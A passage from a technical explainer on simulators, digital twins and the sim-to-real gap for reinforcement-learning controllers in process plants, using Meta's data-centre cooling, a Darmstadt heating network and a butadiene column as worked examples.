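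**The fitted parameters are worth checking.** Fitting software searches for each parameter within a range that the engineer considers possible. If a value ends at the edge of its range, the best fit probably lies outside it. Several parameters of the Darmstadt model ended at their limits, and six of the nine in the office model ended at or right beside theirs. The office model's exterior walls had a fitted heat capacity of 2,499, against a maximum of 2,500, and its interior walls had the minimum conductivity of 5 W/m/K, about 25 times that of ordinary plasterboard. Goldfeder and colleagues considered these material values plausible. They were more suspicious of the heat exchange with the outside air, which was well inside its range but too high for the weather. It was probably compensating for radiation, which the model left out. If so, a value fitted in July sunshine will be wrong on an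 overcast day.

Dake and colleagues' results suggest also fitting the model several times from different starting points and comparing the operating points that each version recommends. Their models made similar predictions but recommended different operating points. This check takes little effort and can warn that the models may be wrong, although matching recommendations wouldn't prove them right.

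Most of this checking has to wait until the plant is running. The *Simulator qualification plan* from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, also accepts data from similar plants, results from engineering codes or expert judgement. None of these can show whether this particular plant has a sticking valve.

### Meta's data centres

Meta built a simulator for the cooling of its data centres because experiments on live servers were too risky. Most of these data centres use outside air for cooling. Dampers mix it with warm exhaust air when it is too cold, a misting chamber cools or humidifies it, and a wall of fans pushes it down to the servers. The air has to stay between 18 and 30 °C, with a relative humidity of 13–80%.

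Meta's engineers had models fitted to sensor data that were very accurate in normal weather, but they didn't trust these models in other weather. Detailed simulations of the air currents could handle new conditions but ran too slowly. So the engineers wrote heat balances for each room or row of servers in Modelica, a language for physical models, and added the building's geometry, materials and equipment. They also re-created the control logic for the cooling equipment.

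The simulator was checked by replaying the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when the outside temperature fell to −2 °F (−19 °C). It started from the conditions at midnight on 7 February and ran for 15 days. After that starting point, it received only the outside air conditions, the server load and the setpoints for temperature and airflow. The simulated supply air temperature was off by 0.5 °F (0.3 °C) on average, with no drift. On 24 random dates across 2021, the error was 1.3 °F (0.7 °C).

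This was a demanding replay, far from ordinary weather, but the small error is partly due to a control loop that holds the supply temperature near its setpoint. The command to the mixing dampers is better evidence, because it swung between 15% and 100% during the storm and Meta reports that the simulator predicted it accurately. Neither error figure covers the temperature at the servers or the energy used by the fans, the two quantities that matter most for choosing an airflow.

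Meta used RL to control airflow. The old logic used a simple formula to calculate the airflow setpoint from the server load, the temperature in the cold aisle (where air enters the servers) and the pressure difference across the servers. Meta trained the replacement entirely offline. Training starts from a state recorded in a real data centre. The program tries various airflow setpoints in the simulator, which returns the next state and a reward for each. The policy learns to imitate the setpoints that score best, and the cycle repeats. Using recorded states keeps the starting points realistic, and the simulator lets the program test setpoints that had not been tried in those states. Meta's engineers also trained the policy on simulated conditions that had never occurred.

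In 2021 the program began setting the supply airflow directly at one pilot region, and the existing equipment carried out its setpoints. Over the next couple of years it cut supply fan energy by 20% on average and water use by 4%, and Meta reports that temperatures never left their permitted range. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so a 20% saving requires only about 7% less air. The water saving is smaller because the building uses water only when the air is too hot or too dry.

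Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. It repeats the pilot's percentages but gives none for the fleet, where the results may differ. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that such reported savings are not always comparable and may be of little use in predicting savings at other sites. Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, which relies more on pumps and heat exchangers and less on fans than the cooling in the older buildings. A learned controller for those data centres would need a different simulator, which engineers would have to validate from scratch.

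## Judging a product sold as a digital twin

Meta built its own simulator, but many plant owners would rather buy one, and the product on offer will often be called a digital twin. The chemical engineers Tanner and Newbery remark in *Digital Twins in the Chemical Process Industries* that everyone seems to be trying to sell one. The name is a poor guide to what the buyer gets, because it can mean a live three-dimensional view of the plant, a program that recognises faults, or a dynamic simulator. A learned controller needs a simulator to train on.

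### One water plant under three definitions

The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual representation that mimics a particular system, is dynamically updated with data from it, can make predictions, and informs decisions that have value. Information has to flow both ways between the twin and the plant, but the return flow can go through a person, such as an operator who reads a forecast and then changes a setpoint.

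*Energy digital twin technology for industrial energy management* (Yu, Patros and colleagues, 2022) explains a stricter division that Kritzinger and colleagues proposed in 2018. In a *digital model*, people move the data between the plant and the software in both directions. In a *digital shadow*, plant data arrive automatically but people carry the results back. Only software with automatic data flow in both directions counts as a *digital twin*.

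The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 30173 (2023), requires a digital twin to have data connections that bring the digital and physical states together at a suitable rate. Its definition does not mention prediction.

A small plant at Aalto University in Finland shows how much these definitions differ. Sierla (2024), in *Digital Twins for Process Industries*, describes it as a laboratory process that heats, pressurises and circulates water through three open tanks and a pressure vessel, with two pumps. Researchers built a dynamic simulation of it. Suppose an engineer uses that simulation in four ways:

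| Use of the simulation | Kritzinger and colleagues | ISO/IEC 30173 | National Academies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer types in readings once and notes the result | Digital model | Probably not a twin | Not a twin, because nothing keeps it updated |
| Sensors feed it, and a screen shows the present state | Digital shadow | Twin | Not a twin, because it predicts nothing |
| Sensors feed it, and an operator uses its forecast to set a pump's speed | Digital shadow | Twin | Twin |
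| Sensors feed it, and it sets the pump's speed itself | Digital twin | Twin | Twin |

All four rows use the same equations, including any errors in them. A simulation that gets the vessel pressure wrong still meets the strictest definition of a digital twin once it sets the pump speed. The idea is also older than the term "digital twin". The National Academies point out that MPC has long combined a model with plant data in a two-way loop.

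The automatic path back to the plant hardly matters for testing a learned controller. The controller makes the decisions, and the simulation has to predict how the plant would respond, usually while running faster than real time and disconnected from the plant. If a product writes setpoints by itself, the owner is buying a second controller, which needs its own acceptance criteria.

### Why a twin can match the sensors and still be wrong

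The Aalto twin runs beside the real process and compares its values with the sensor readings. Where they differ, a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative part) adjusts simulation parameters, such as the pressure losses in the pipes, until the two agree. Sierla reports that the developers found very close agreement at the sensors, but warns that nobody knows how well the simulation matches the process anywhere else.

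Agreement between the twin and the plant is weak evidence that the twin is accurate, even at the sensors, because the correction is designed to make them agree. A level controller hid the 5% flow error in the tank example in the same way.

For example, suppose a pump that lifts water to a higher tank produces 1.0 bar at full speed. Lifting the water takes 0.5 bar, and the other 0.5 bar pushes 10 litres a minute through the pipe, where friction rises with the square of the flow. Wear then lowers the pump's pressure to 0.82 bar, which leaves 0.32 bar for friction and reduces the flow to 8 litres a minute. If the twin has no parameter for pump wear, it will raise the pipe's friction coefficient by 56% instead, which also lowers its flow to 8 litres a minute and so matches the flow meter exactly.

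A learned controller then slows the pump to 75% of full speed to save electricity. The pump's pressure falls with the square of its speed, to 56% of its full-speed value. In the twin this leaves 0.56 bar, enough to lift the water and move 2.8 litres a minute. The real pump produces 0.46 bar, which is too little to lift the water, so the flow stops.

A fair test of a self-correcting twin is therefore to replay past operation with the correction switched off. The buyer should also ask for a log of the adjusted parameters, since a 50% rise in a pipe's friction, for example, is a good reason to inspect the pump. According to Sierla, most published work on process-industry twins does not describe the adjustment in much detail.

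Some digital twins are wrong from the start because they are based on old drawings. Piping diagrams leave out the pipe lengths, bends and heights that determine pressure losses, and many older plants have no usable 3D design file. Where one exists, it shows the plant as designed, before decades of alterations. To model the Aalto process, researchers had to measure the components by hand, which would be a very large job in a refinery. Laser scanning captures the plant as it stands, but software still has to recognise the pipes and valves in the scan.

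### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Sellers often describe a twin as validated. The National Academies use that word for one of three checks, and the 10 m² tank from the previous section can illustrate all three.

**Verification** means checking that the program solves its own equations correctly. If inflow exceeds outflow by 0.1 m³/min, the computed level should rise by 1 cm a minute. A program can pass this check even if the inflow value it uses is wrong.

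**Validation** means finding out how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Here, someone has to compare the computed level with the level in the real tank. A twin may be accurate enough for monthly energy reports but useless for judging valve movements one minute apart, so "validated" means little unless the seller says for which use.

**Uncertainty quantification** means estimating how far the predictions could be off, taking every source of error into account. Since a 1% meter error alone shifts this tank's level by 12 cm in an hour, a forecast of a 60 cm rise should come with a range of at least 48 to 72 cm.

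The Academies want a twin's output to include the confidence in each prediction. They also found that engineering lacks standards for reporting these checks, so two sellers can both claim validation after doing very different amounts of work. A twin that keeps updating itself can also drift from the version that passed. Willcox and Segundo, the chair and study director of the Academies' committee, write in *The role of computational science in digital twins* that twins updated in real time need continual checking, which was not yet computationally feasible in 2024. For a single column, the owner can at least repeat the tests at intervals and after changes.

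### Claims about twins

The best-known criticism of digital twins comes from the same National Academies committee. It reported that people at several of its information-gathering sessions felt the publicity around twins outweighed the evidence of success. These were the impressions of invited experts, and nobody had counted successes and failures. The committee accepted that some twins had been useful, but concluded that misinformation and disagreement over terms make it hard to tell what is true from what people hope for.

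In *Properties and Characteristics of Digital Twins*, Schweiger and Barth (2023) searched more than 1,300 company websites, mostly Swiss, and found 90 definitions of a digital twin. Only 8 of the 90 mentioned a data link between the twin and its counterpart, compared with 199 of 233 academic definitions in an earlier review by another team. The companies wrote mainly about what a twin can do (61 definitions) and what it is for (47). Nineteen promised a one-to-one copy of the real thing, while eight said the copy only had to be good enough for its purpose.

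A product may have a data link even if its marketing page doesn't mention one, so we can't tell from these counts how many products fall short. Schweiger and Barth also doubt that the term is just a buzzword, because so few of the companies define it. Promising a one-to-one copy is a worse sign than leaving out the data link. Willcox and Segundo stress that a twin should be fit for its purpose and that an exact replica is often unnecessary, and no simulator of a distillation column is close to being one.

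Vendors also shape the definition around their products. Yu and colleagues compared nine industrial definitions and found that some, including Microsoft's, highlighted the strengths of the company's own platform. They also note that well-known process simulation programs are now becoming recognised as digital twins. The new label did not change the accuracy of those programs. Sierla describes the more worrying case of companies selling black-box models as twins because the term has marketing value. A buyer usually wants a twin for conditions outside the recorded data, where such models are least reliable.

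### Single machines and whole plants

Savolainen and Knudsen (2021), in *Contrasting Digital Twin Vision of Manufacturing with the Industrial Reality*, compared the claims made for digital twins with what factories could do. They drew on published research and their own industrial projects but did not measure any twins themselves. Their main conclusion was that twins of single machines or process steps were feasible and already in use, while twins of whole production systems mostly were not.

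One of their reasons applies especially to process plants. In continuous production, an intermediate tank can delay the effect of a change by minutes to days, and a small adjustment upstream may have no visible effect on the product. Fast updates are therefore less useful for a plant-wide twin, and the twin is harder to check because the evidence arrives late and mixed with the effects of other changes. Improvements in computing since 2021 have not shortened these delays.

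Savolainen and Knudsen cite one ambitious case, a petrochemical twin by Min and colleagues that covered five major facilities and more than 400 control indicators. Min and colleagues reported better performance, but also difficulty handling the dynamics. They had optimised the current process settings but had not found the best overall financial result.

This is fairly encouraging for the owner of the butadiene column, since one column is much closer to a single machine than to a whole refinery. It is also a reason to distrust an offer that starts with the entire site. Savolainen and Knudsen add that suppliers who have installed the same equipment many times may be better placed to build its twin than an owner with one example. A buyer can therefore ask for the errors the supplier measured at its other installations.

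### Surveys of users

Two industry surveys seem to contradict each other. In *How oil & gas and chemicals companies can drive value with digital twins*, Hou and Costanzo report on a 2025 survey of those industries by the consulting firm EY. Half the companies were already using digital twins, but only 14% of respondents at those companies said the technology was living up to expectations. Hexagon's *Digital Twin Trends Report Findings* says the benefits "far surpass initial expectations". Hexagon sells digital twin software, and its marketing director wrote the article.

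EY asked people at companies with twins whether the technology had met their expectations. The result depends on how high those expectations were, and after years of publicity they may have been very high. The article gives neither the number of respondents nor the exact question. EY also has an interest in the answer, since it blames the disappointment on poor strategy and sells help with strategy and implementation.

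Hexagon surveyed senior executives in many industries, including car making and construction. Voronoi's *Ranked* (2025), a chart made from Hexagon's data, gives the sample as 660 executives in 11 countries. Hexagon compared two groups to show that twins exceed expectations. Among executives whose organisations had no twin, 19% expected one to improve collaboration significantly, while 44% of users reported notable benefits there. This comparison can't show whether twins exceeded anyone's expectations, because the users may have expected far more than the non-users did, and high expectations would have been a good reason to buy a twin.

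Hexagon also reports high financial returns. Of the executives with a system for tracking returns, 92% put them above 10%. But only 46% had such a system, and companies whose projects are going well may be more willing to measure their returns.

Both surveys could be accurate reports of what people answered. A company can find that its engineers work together better and still be disappointed with a twin that was supposed to transform the plant. Neither survey compared a predicted temperature or level with a measured one. Hou and Costanzo mention less time spent driving to and working at remote sites as one benefit, but a twin can provide that by showing live readings in an office, without predicting anything. An accurate simulator can still disappoint everyone if it is too hard to use.

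Academic surveys have much the same limits. *An Empirical Analysis of Digital Twin Adoption* (Zech, Clark and Breu, 2025) reports an online survey of industrial practitioners about their practices, the barriers they met and what they wanted. It starts from the view that the full potential of twins is still untapped and looks for the reasons. The answers are probably older than the publication date suggests, because *Online Survey on Digital Twin Adoption* (Zech, 2022) invited practitioners and researchers to take part in what appears to be the same survey through a mailing list in February 2022. People who answer such an invitation are likely to be interested in twins already. Studies of opinions about twins are common, and *Practical insights into the perception of digital twins* (Fett, Wilking and colleagues, 2025) draws on 27 existing surveys and interview studies.

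### How many published twins act on a plant

Reviews of published twins are more informative because they record what each twin did. Schweiger and Barth report that, of the 43 manufacturing publications Kritzinger and colleagues examined, 8 described automatic data flow in both directions. They also cite a count by Enders and Hoßbach of 87 applications that their developers called twins. Of these, 23 had no connection to the real object, 39 had a one-way connection, and 25 had a two-way connection.

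Those counts cover many industries and are several years old. Counts for the process industries are smaller and use less helpful categories. Yu and colleagues found only about 50 papers on twins for process heat and energy efficiency, compared with more than 1,000 on manufacturing. In the food industry, *Can a byte improve our bite?* (Henrichs, Noack and colleagues, 2022) found that nearly all twins did some monitoring and many made predictions, but relatively few controlled a process or recommended actions to people. Sierla summarises seven process-industry twins, whose uses include finding the fastest safe start-up of an air separation plant and estimating conditions inside a furnace where sensors can't survive. By Sierla's descriptions, none of the seven sends commands to its plant automatically.

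*Learning Paradigms and Modelling Methodologies for Digital Twins in Process Industry* (Mayr, Chasparis and Küng, 2024) reviews 31 studies. More than half of the twins in them are classifiers, which, for example, sort readings into normal and faulty. Such a classifier may be useful to operators, but a controller can't train on it because it can't compute how the column level will change if the steam valve opens by one point. One of the 31 studies used RL, and the review marks it as having no experiments. The review probably under-represents conventional simulators, because its search required machine-learning terms such as "supervised".

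Nearly all of the 31 report experiments, but Mayr and colleagues accepted tests on synthetic data as well as real data, so an experiment in their table may not have involved a plant. "Validation" is similarly broad in *Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025), which reviews 80 studies of twins that work together, in any field. It classes 72 as validation research, which mostly meant building a prototype or running a simulation. Eight of the 80 had reached a deployed prototype and one was operational.

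The way a review selects papers can also inflate the share of success stories. *Digital Twins and Their Applications in Modeling Different Levels of Manufacturing Systems* (2025) excluded papers that did not state a quantitative improvement. That is a sensible way to collect examples of benefits, but it leaves out projects that found none. None of these reviews counts how many process-industry twins both act on a plant and have reported error figures for unseen plant data, which is the number a buyer would most want.

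### What to ask the seller

A buyer can get better evidence from questions about the particular product than from any survey. The answers below are invented for an example in which a learned controller will train on a digital twin of the butadiene column.

| Question | An answer that settles little | An answer the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Which variables does it predict? | "The entire column" | Level, pressure and bottom purity, given the feed, the reflux and the two valve positions |
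| How large is the error on data it has never seen? | "It is 99% accurate" | With updating off, the level is within 2 points after 30 minutes in 95% of replays from three withheld weeks |
| Over what range? | "All normal operation" | Feed at 70–105% of design flow, steam valve 30–60% open, summer and winter |
| How often does it update? | "In real time" | It reads the sensors every minute and refits two heat-transfer values once a day, with a log |
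| Who checks it? | "Our own specialists" | The plant's process engineer, using records the seller has not seen |
| Has anyone tested it on an upset? | "It can simulate any scenario" | Replays of a lost feed and a steam failure, with the shutdown logic included |

A figure like 99% could refer to a forecast only one minute ahead. The 30 minutes in the table cover the slow swing in level worked out earlier for this column. Steam use needs a figure too, because the owner wants to save at least 5% of the steam, and a twin whose steam use is off by 5% can't confirm that saving unless the error is the same for the old and new controllers.

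The range should cover the moves the learned controller may make as well as the conditions it may meet. One of Sierla's seven twins, for a plant producing yellow phosphorus, is a neural network trained to match the plant's measured energy consumption. Its developers searched it for the settings that use the least energy. As with the vinyl acetate models in the previous section, a search like this can settle on a point where the model predicts a better result than the plant would give, so the seller should show the model's errors at the recommended settings as well as the usual ones.

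The owner can make the independent check fairly cheap by withholding some weeks of plant records before signing anything. The seller builds the twin from the rest, the plant's engineer runs it on the withheld weeks, and the contract makes part of the payment depend on the twin staying within an agreed error limit. The seller may object that the withheld weeks contain a faulty sensor or an unusual feedstock. That could be a fair reason to question the limit, but the twin will have to cope with both in use.

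A good answer about upsets is the hardest to get. Willcox and Segundo warn that machine learning tuned for good average performance can make large errors on rare events. Some developers use a twin because records of failures are scarce. Wang and colleagues, whose work Sierla summarises, drove the twin of an autoclave (a pressurised oven) into abnormal states to generate training data for a fault detector. But when there are few records of real failures, there is also little to check the simulated ones against.

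Sierla also found that the published twins left out safety functions and safety instrumented systems. On the butadiene column, such a twin would let the level climb past 85% with the steam still on, when the real shutdown system would already have acted. A controller trained on it could learn to recover from situations that the real plant would never reach, and the twin would not show how often the controller caused a shutdown. If the seller has no upset to show, the owner's archive may well contain a pump trip or a lost feed from the past few years, which an engineer could replay in a few days.

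## Why a controller that wins in simulation can lose on the plant

A controller trained in a simulator that reproduces a recorded pump trip quite well can still do worse on the plant than the controller it replaces. Engineers call the difference between a controller's performance in simulation and on the plant the sim-to-real gap. The gap has several causes, and most projects face more than one at once, so a disappointing trial is hard to explain. The heating network in Darmstadt is a good first case because its engineers published both the simulated and the real results.

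### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

The network supplies heat at 70 °C during production and 55 °C otherwise. Lademann and colleagues describe an RL program that had three options for each of four components, giving 81 combinations. It could switch the boiler and each of the two heat and power units off or run them at one of two temperature setpoints, and it could charge, discharge or idle the heat store. Once started, a heat and power unit had to run for at least three hours.

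| | Simulation (90 days), old rules | Simulation, RL | Real network (3 days), old rules | Real network, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run of the heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

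In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature. On the real network, it cost about 4% more to run than the rules, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. Its only remaining advantage was a 1% reduction in CO₂.

The old rules also performed differently on the real network, costing less and running five points more efficiently than in the simulator. Either the simulator underestimated them or the three real days were easier than the 90 simulated ones. The difference in days can't explain the whole result, though, because the team gave both controllers the same heat and electricity demand in the real trial. The reward, which combines costs and penalties, also worsened far more for RL, with the combined penalty rising from 15 a day in simulation to 99 on the network, compared with a rise from about 20 to 32 for the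 rules.

The trial lasted only three days, and the two controllers started from different states. A store that is hot at the start supplies heat whose cost is not counted in the trial, and dividing the cost by the energy supplied only partly corrects for this. A unit can fit at most six or seven 11-hour runs into three days, so the wear figures mean little. The 0.3 ct difference in cost could easily be luck. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, and at the very least, the 18% saving did not appear.

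Trials this short are common. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) counted a total of 43 days across all the peer-reviewed field experiments with RL in homes that its authors knew of. At least one project has since run RL in several buildings for a whole heating season.

The Darmstadt simulator's energy totals were within 5–6% of the real ones over two days. Lademann, Clement and colleagues report in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies* that an earlier calibration was 13.3% too low on electricity and 11.6% too low on gas over 24 hours. The old rule-based control strategy was running during that earlier check. If it was also running during the later one, the engineers had tested the model only on the kind of operation that strategy produces. The RL program kept the store switching between charging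 and discharging, and a model can be accurate under the old strategy but inaccurate under such frequent switching. This explanation is a guess, since the study did not isolate the cause.

The trial is part of a larger benchmark accepted by *Advances in Applied Energy*. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) released the benchmark's data in *Supplementary Material*, including simulated and real runs of MPC and of a controller based on market bidding. Those runs could narrow down the cause. If MPC's performance dropped as much as RL's between simulation and reality, the simulator is the more likely cause, but if only RL's dropped, the training is worth examining.

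### Wrong parameters and missing delays

A single wrong number can make a controller unstable even when the simulator's equations have the right form. Let y be the distance of a vessel's level from its setpoint, and suppose each correction takes effect d minutes after the reading that prompted it:

dy/dt = −K × y(t − d)

K combines how hard the controller reacts with how strongly the valve affects the level. Without a delay, the level returns smoothly to its setpoint for any positive K. With a delay, the controller keeps correcting an error that has already disappeared, so the level can overshoot.

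The limit is the point at which a swing neither grows nor fades. Try y = cos(ωt), whose rate of change is −ω sin(ωt). The right-hand side becomes −K cos(ωt − ωd), which equals −K sin(ωt) if ωd is a quarter of a full turn, or π/2. The two sides then match when ω = K, which gives

K × d = π/2 ≈ 1.57

The swings die out below this value and grow above it. *Delay equations in biology*, lecture notes from the University of Pittsburgh, derives the same limit for a population whose growth responds late to crowding. *Asymptotic Stability Condition for Linear Differential-Difference Equation with N Delays* (Hara, Miyazaki and Morii, 1996) gives this limit as a necessary and sufficient condition for stability.

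Suppose the simulator has a delay of 1 minute and training settles on a gain K of 1 per minute. The product of gain and delay is 1, and each swing is less than a quarter of the size of the one before, so the controller looks excellent in the simulator. If the real delay is 2 minutes, the product is 2. Each swing then lasts about 7.5 minutes and is nearly twice as large as the last. A disturbance of half a point would grow to between six and seven points in half an hour, taking the column's level outside its soft limit of five points.

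A neural network has no fixed gain, but close to the setpoint its output usually changes roughly in proportion to the error, so the same limit applies to small swings. Training that rewards quick error correction also favors a higher gain when the simulated delay is short.

Because stability depends only on the product of gain and delay, an error in the valve model can destabilize the loop just as an error in the delay can. If the real valve passes 60% more flow per point than the simulated one, K rises from 1 to 1.6, and the loop is unstable even with the correct delay of 1 minute. A change in load can have the same effect. The 10 m³ pipe in the section on simulators delays a change by 5 minutes at full flow and about 7 minutes at 70% flow. With a gain of 0.25 per minute, the product is 1.25 at full flow and about 1.8 at 70% flow, so the loop is unstable at the lower flow and tests at full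 load would not reveal it.

### Sticking valves, noise and hidden states

Sticking valves cause a slower swing. Suppose the column's bottom valve has to be 45% open to hold the level steady, but it sticks and then jumps 2 points at a time, from 44% to 46%. At 44% the level rises by 0.1 points a minute, and at 46% it falls at the same rate. The valve can't rest at a position that holds the level steady, so the controller keeps moving it back and forth. This swing never appears in a simulator with a perfect valve.

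Measurement noise does the most harm to a controller that reacts to changes between readings. If it moves a valve by 5 points for every point the level appears to rise in a minute, an error of 0.4 points in one reading moves the valve by 2 points even though the level hasn't changed. Some controllers fail almost completely when given real measurements. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) took an agent trained in simulation and tested it on a small benchmark platform, first with only its inputs coming from the real world and then with the whole system real. Its normalised score was below 0.03 in both tests.

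The plant also has states that no sensor measures. In Darmstadt, each heat store has three temperature sensors. Hot water floats on cold in sharp layers, so three readings can't show accurately how much heat the store holds. The RL program relied more heavily than the rules did on the store, the component it could observe least well.

A controller can miss a state that a sensor does measure if the data arrives late. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Reinforcement Learning-Based Industrial Dispatching through Execution Semantics* (Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) studies programs that assign jobs to factory machines. These programs rely on messages that arrive at different times, so a machine listed as free may have broken down by the time a program assigns it a job. Hoss and Klarmann's software records the data the program had, the order it gave, whether the factory's systems accepted the order, what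 happened on the shop floor, and whether a person stepped in. When an order fails, engineers can use this log to check whether the program's data showed the obstacle. If it did, the program made the mistake; otherwise, better training on the same data won't help much. Hoss and Klarmann tested this only in simulation, but a plant could keep the same kind of log cheaply, and it would make failed trials much easier to diagnose.

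### Drift

Even a perfect simulator becomes outdated as the plant changes. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, divides the gap between simulation and reality into errors in the model and drift in the real machine. In an accelerator, drift comes from temperature, radiation damage and parts that settle. On the column, it would come from a worn pump or a fouled reboiler, which delivers less heat for the same steam. Lademann and colleagues add larger changes, such as new equipment or a different energy tariff, which may require the team to adapt the simulator and retrain the controller.

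A short trial can miss drift. If fouling lowers the reboiler's heat transfer by 1% a month, nobody will notice it in a three-day test, but after a year the steam valve will need a clearly different position for the same feed. The integral term in a PID loop corrects for this. A learned controller may not, unless its training included such changes or a lower-level loop handles the correction.

### Training finds the simulator's mistakes

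Training makes all of these errors matter more because it selects controllers for their simulated score. A controller can score well because it is good or because the simulator overestimates its performance.

Suppose a team compares 1,000 controllers, each of which would save 5% of the steam on the real column. The simulator's estimate for each one is off by a random amount, with no bias and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best-looking controller will on average appear to save about 11.5%, but on the plant it will save 5%. The gap between simulated and real savings grows as the team compares more controllers, even though the simulator is unbiased.

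In practice, similar controllers share many of the simulator's errors, which weakens this effect. RL can strengthen it, because it moves step by step towards higher scores instead of drawing controllers at random, and so it will move towards a simulator flaw that raises the score. The optimiser that Dake and colleagues ran on models of a vinyl acetate plant similarly settled on operating points where the models overstated the profit.

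Nobody chose Darmstadt's old rules for their score in the simulator, so the simulator had no particular tendency to overstate their performance. This may partly explain why the rules' operating cost was lower on the real network than in simulation, while RL's was higher. A simulated saving should therefore be reduced before it goes into a business case. Running the finished controller on a second simulator that wasn't used in training gives a fairer estimate, though it won't reveal errors that both simulators share.

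### One pendulum, two models

The clearest laboratory evidence on model quality comes from a pendulum balanced upright on a moving cart. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained one controller on a detailed model of their equipment and another on a simplified linear model that left out friction and some of the rotational energy. They used the same network design, reward and training method for both, but tuned settings such as the learning rate separately. Both controllers learned to balance the pendulum in simulation.

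They then ran each controller five times on the real cart. Without retraining, the controller from the detailed model kept the pendulum upright and recovered from taps that moved it by as much as 14 degrees. The controller from the simplified model failed in three of its five runs, though nobody touched the pendulum. The pendulum fell within 5 seconds in one run, and the cart ran off the track after about 4 seconds in another and almost 30 seconds in the third. In the other two runs, the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds while the motor shook the cart back and forth.

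Xu and Tran had also simulated the weaker controller on the detailed model. The pendulum stayed up and the motion looked almost the same as before, except that the cart went slightly past its limit of 20 cm from the centre. That single run gave hardly any warning. A much clearer warning came from a broader test with 80,979 simulated starting states, in which the weaker controller stabilised the detailed model in 20% of cases and the better controller in 57%. The percentages themselves mean little, because the researchers searched around starting states that had already worked, but the difference between them is large.

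They traced part of the failure to friction on the cart. The missing terms had seemed unimportant in the uncontrolled pendulum. Under the weaker controller, cart friction ranked fifth of 12 parameters in its effect on the motion, compared with ninth under the better controller, and a motor constant ranked second instead of fifth. To learn which parameters to measure carefully, an engineer should therefore repeat the sensitivity check with the trained controller in the loop. Five runs of one controller of each kind are a small sample, and a chemical plant can differ from its model in many more ways than a cart can.

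### What each remedy assumes

**Better identification** means fitting the simulator's parameters more closely to plant data. It works if the equations have the right form and the data can separate one parameter from another. On the vessel with the 2-minute delay, a single step test would reveal the error. Fitting cannot reproduce a sticking valve if the model has no term for sticking. The Darmstadt team roughly halved its errors in energy totals between the two published checks, but the controller still did not transfer well.

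**Training over randomised parameters**, or domain randomisation, is a way to train a controller when the plant's exact parameters are unknown. Each simulated run uses different values, such as a delay from 0.5 to 3 minutes or a valve that sticks by up to 3 points, so the controller has to learn moves that work across the whole range. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* cites two teams that used this method to transfer controllers to real accelerators with little or no further training.

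The method assumes that the real plant lies within the chosen range, and making a controller robust across that range can make it slower. To be stable at a 3-minute delay, a fixed gain has to stay below 0.52 per minute, a third of the limit for a 1-minute delay, so the controller will be sluggish if the real delay is short. A network with memory can do better by estimating the delay from the plant's response to its recent moves. Xu and Tran cite a success in robotics that combined this kind of network with randomised training on a crude model. Training normally maximises the average reward, but a controller with a good average may still be unstable at the longest delays, so the team also needs to check the results for the worst parameter values separately.

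**Fine-tuning on the plant** continues training with real data. It can correct errors nobody has identified, if the plant can tolerate some experiments and supply enough data. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that RL should keep learning after deployment, cites a robot-grasping method that needed 5,000 real attempts where an earlier approach needed 580,000. At one move a minute, the column would take three and a half days to supply 5,000 samples and more than 13 months to supply 580,000. Samples from steady operation also resemble one another far more than separate grasps do, so 5,000 of them contain less information.

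Plants change over time, so a fixed controller gradually becomes unsuitable. Continual learning is meant to address this drift, but a controller that learns while running the plant is no longer the one that passed the tests. On a hazardous process, it is safer to collect data continuously, retrain offline, and let the new version take over only after it has passed the relevant tests.

**Computed bounds** try to put a guaranteed limit on the gap. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, start from simple equations f that predict the next state from the present state x and the action u. They compare these with a detailed simulator that includes random effects, and look for a function γ such that

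|average next state in the simulator − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

holds for each state variable, in every state and for every action.

Their method picks sample states so that every possible state lies near one of them. It runs the simulator many times from each sample and fits a γ at least as large as every gap it finds. It then adds a margin for the states between samples, based on how fast the behaviour can change from one state to the next, and another for the error in estimating an average from a limited number of runs. A controller designed to withstand any disturbance up to γ should then also work in the detailed simulator.

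They tested the new controller on a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller based on the group's earlier method, which ignored random effects, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while the new one collided in none of 1,000. The formal guarantee is weaker than that result because it covers the robot's average path, with a probability of about 96%, and individual runs can hit an obstacle that the average path misses.

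The bound also does not yet apply to a real machine, because it measures the gap between simple equations and a better simulator, which is assumed to be close to reality. An earlier version by Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, represents the gap with a neural network and has the same limitation. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to use real data in future work. The published bound is also very loose. It allows the robot's position to be off by about 0.11 units after each time step, when the robot can move at most 0.01 units in that time.

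The main obstacle for a process plant is the number of state variables. The robot has three, while the simulated Column A has 82. Sampling every combination of two values per variable would take 2⁸², or about 5 × 10²⁴, starting states. An engineer could instead try to bound the error in a few important outputs, such as the level and the pressure, over a narrow operating envelope. But the data would have to come from the plant, where nobody can start the column from a chosen state a thousand times.

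## Testing the control system against a simulated plant

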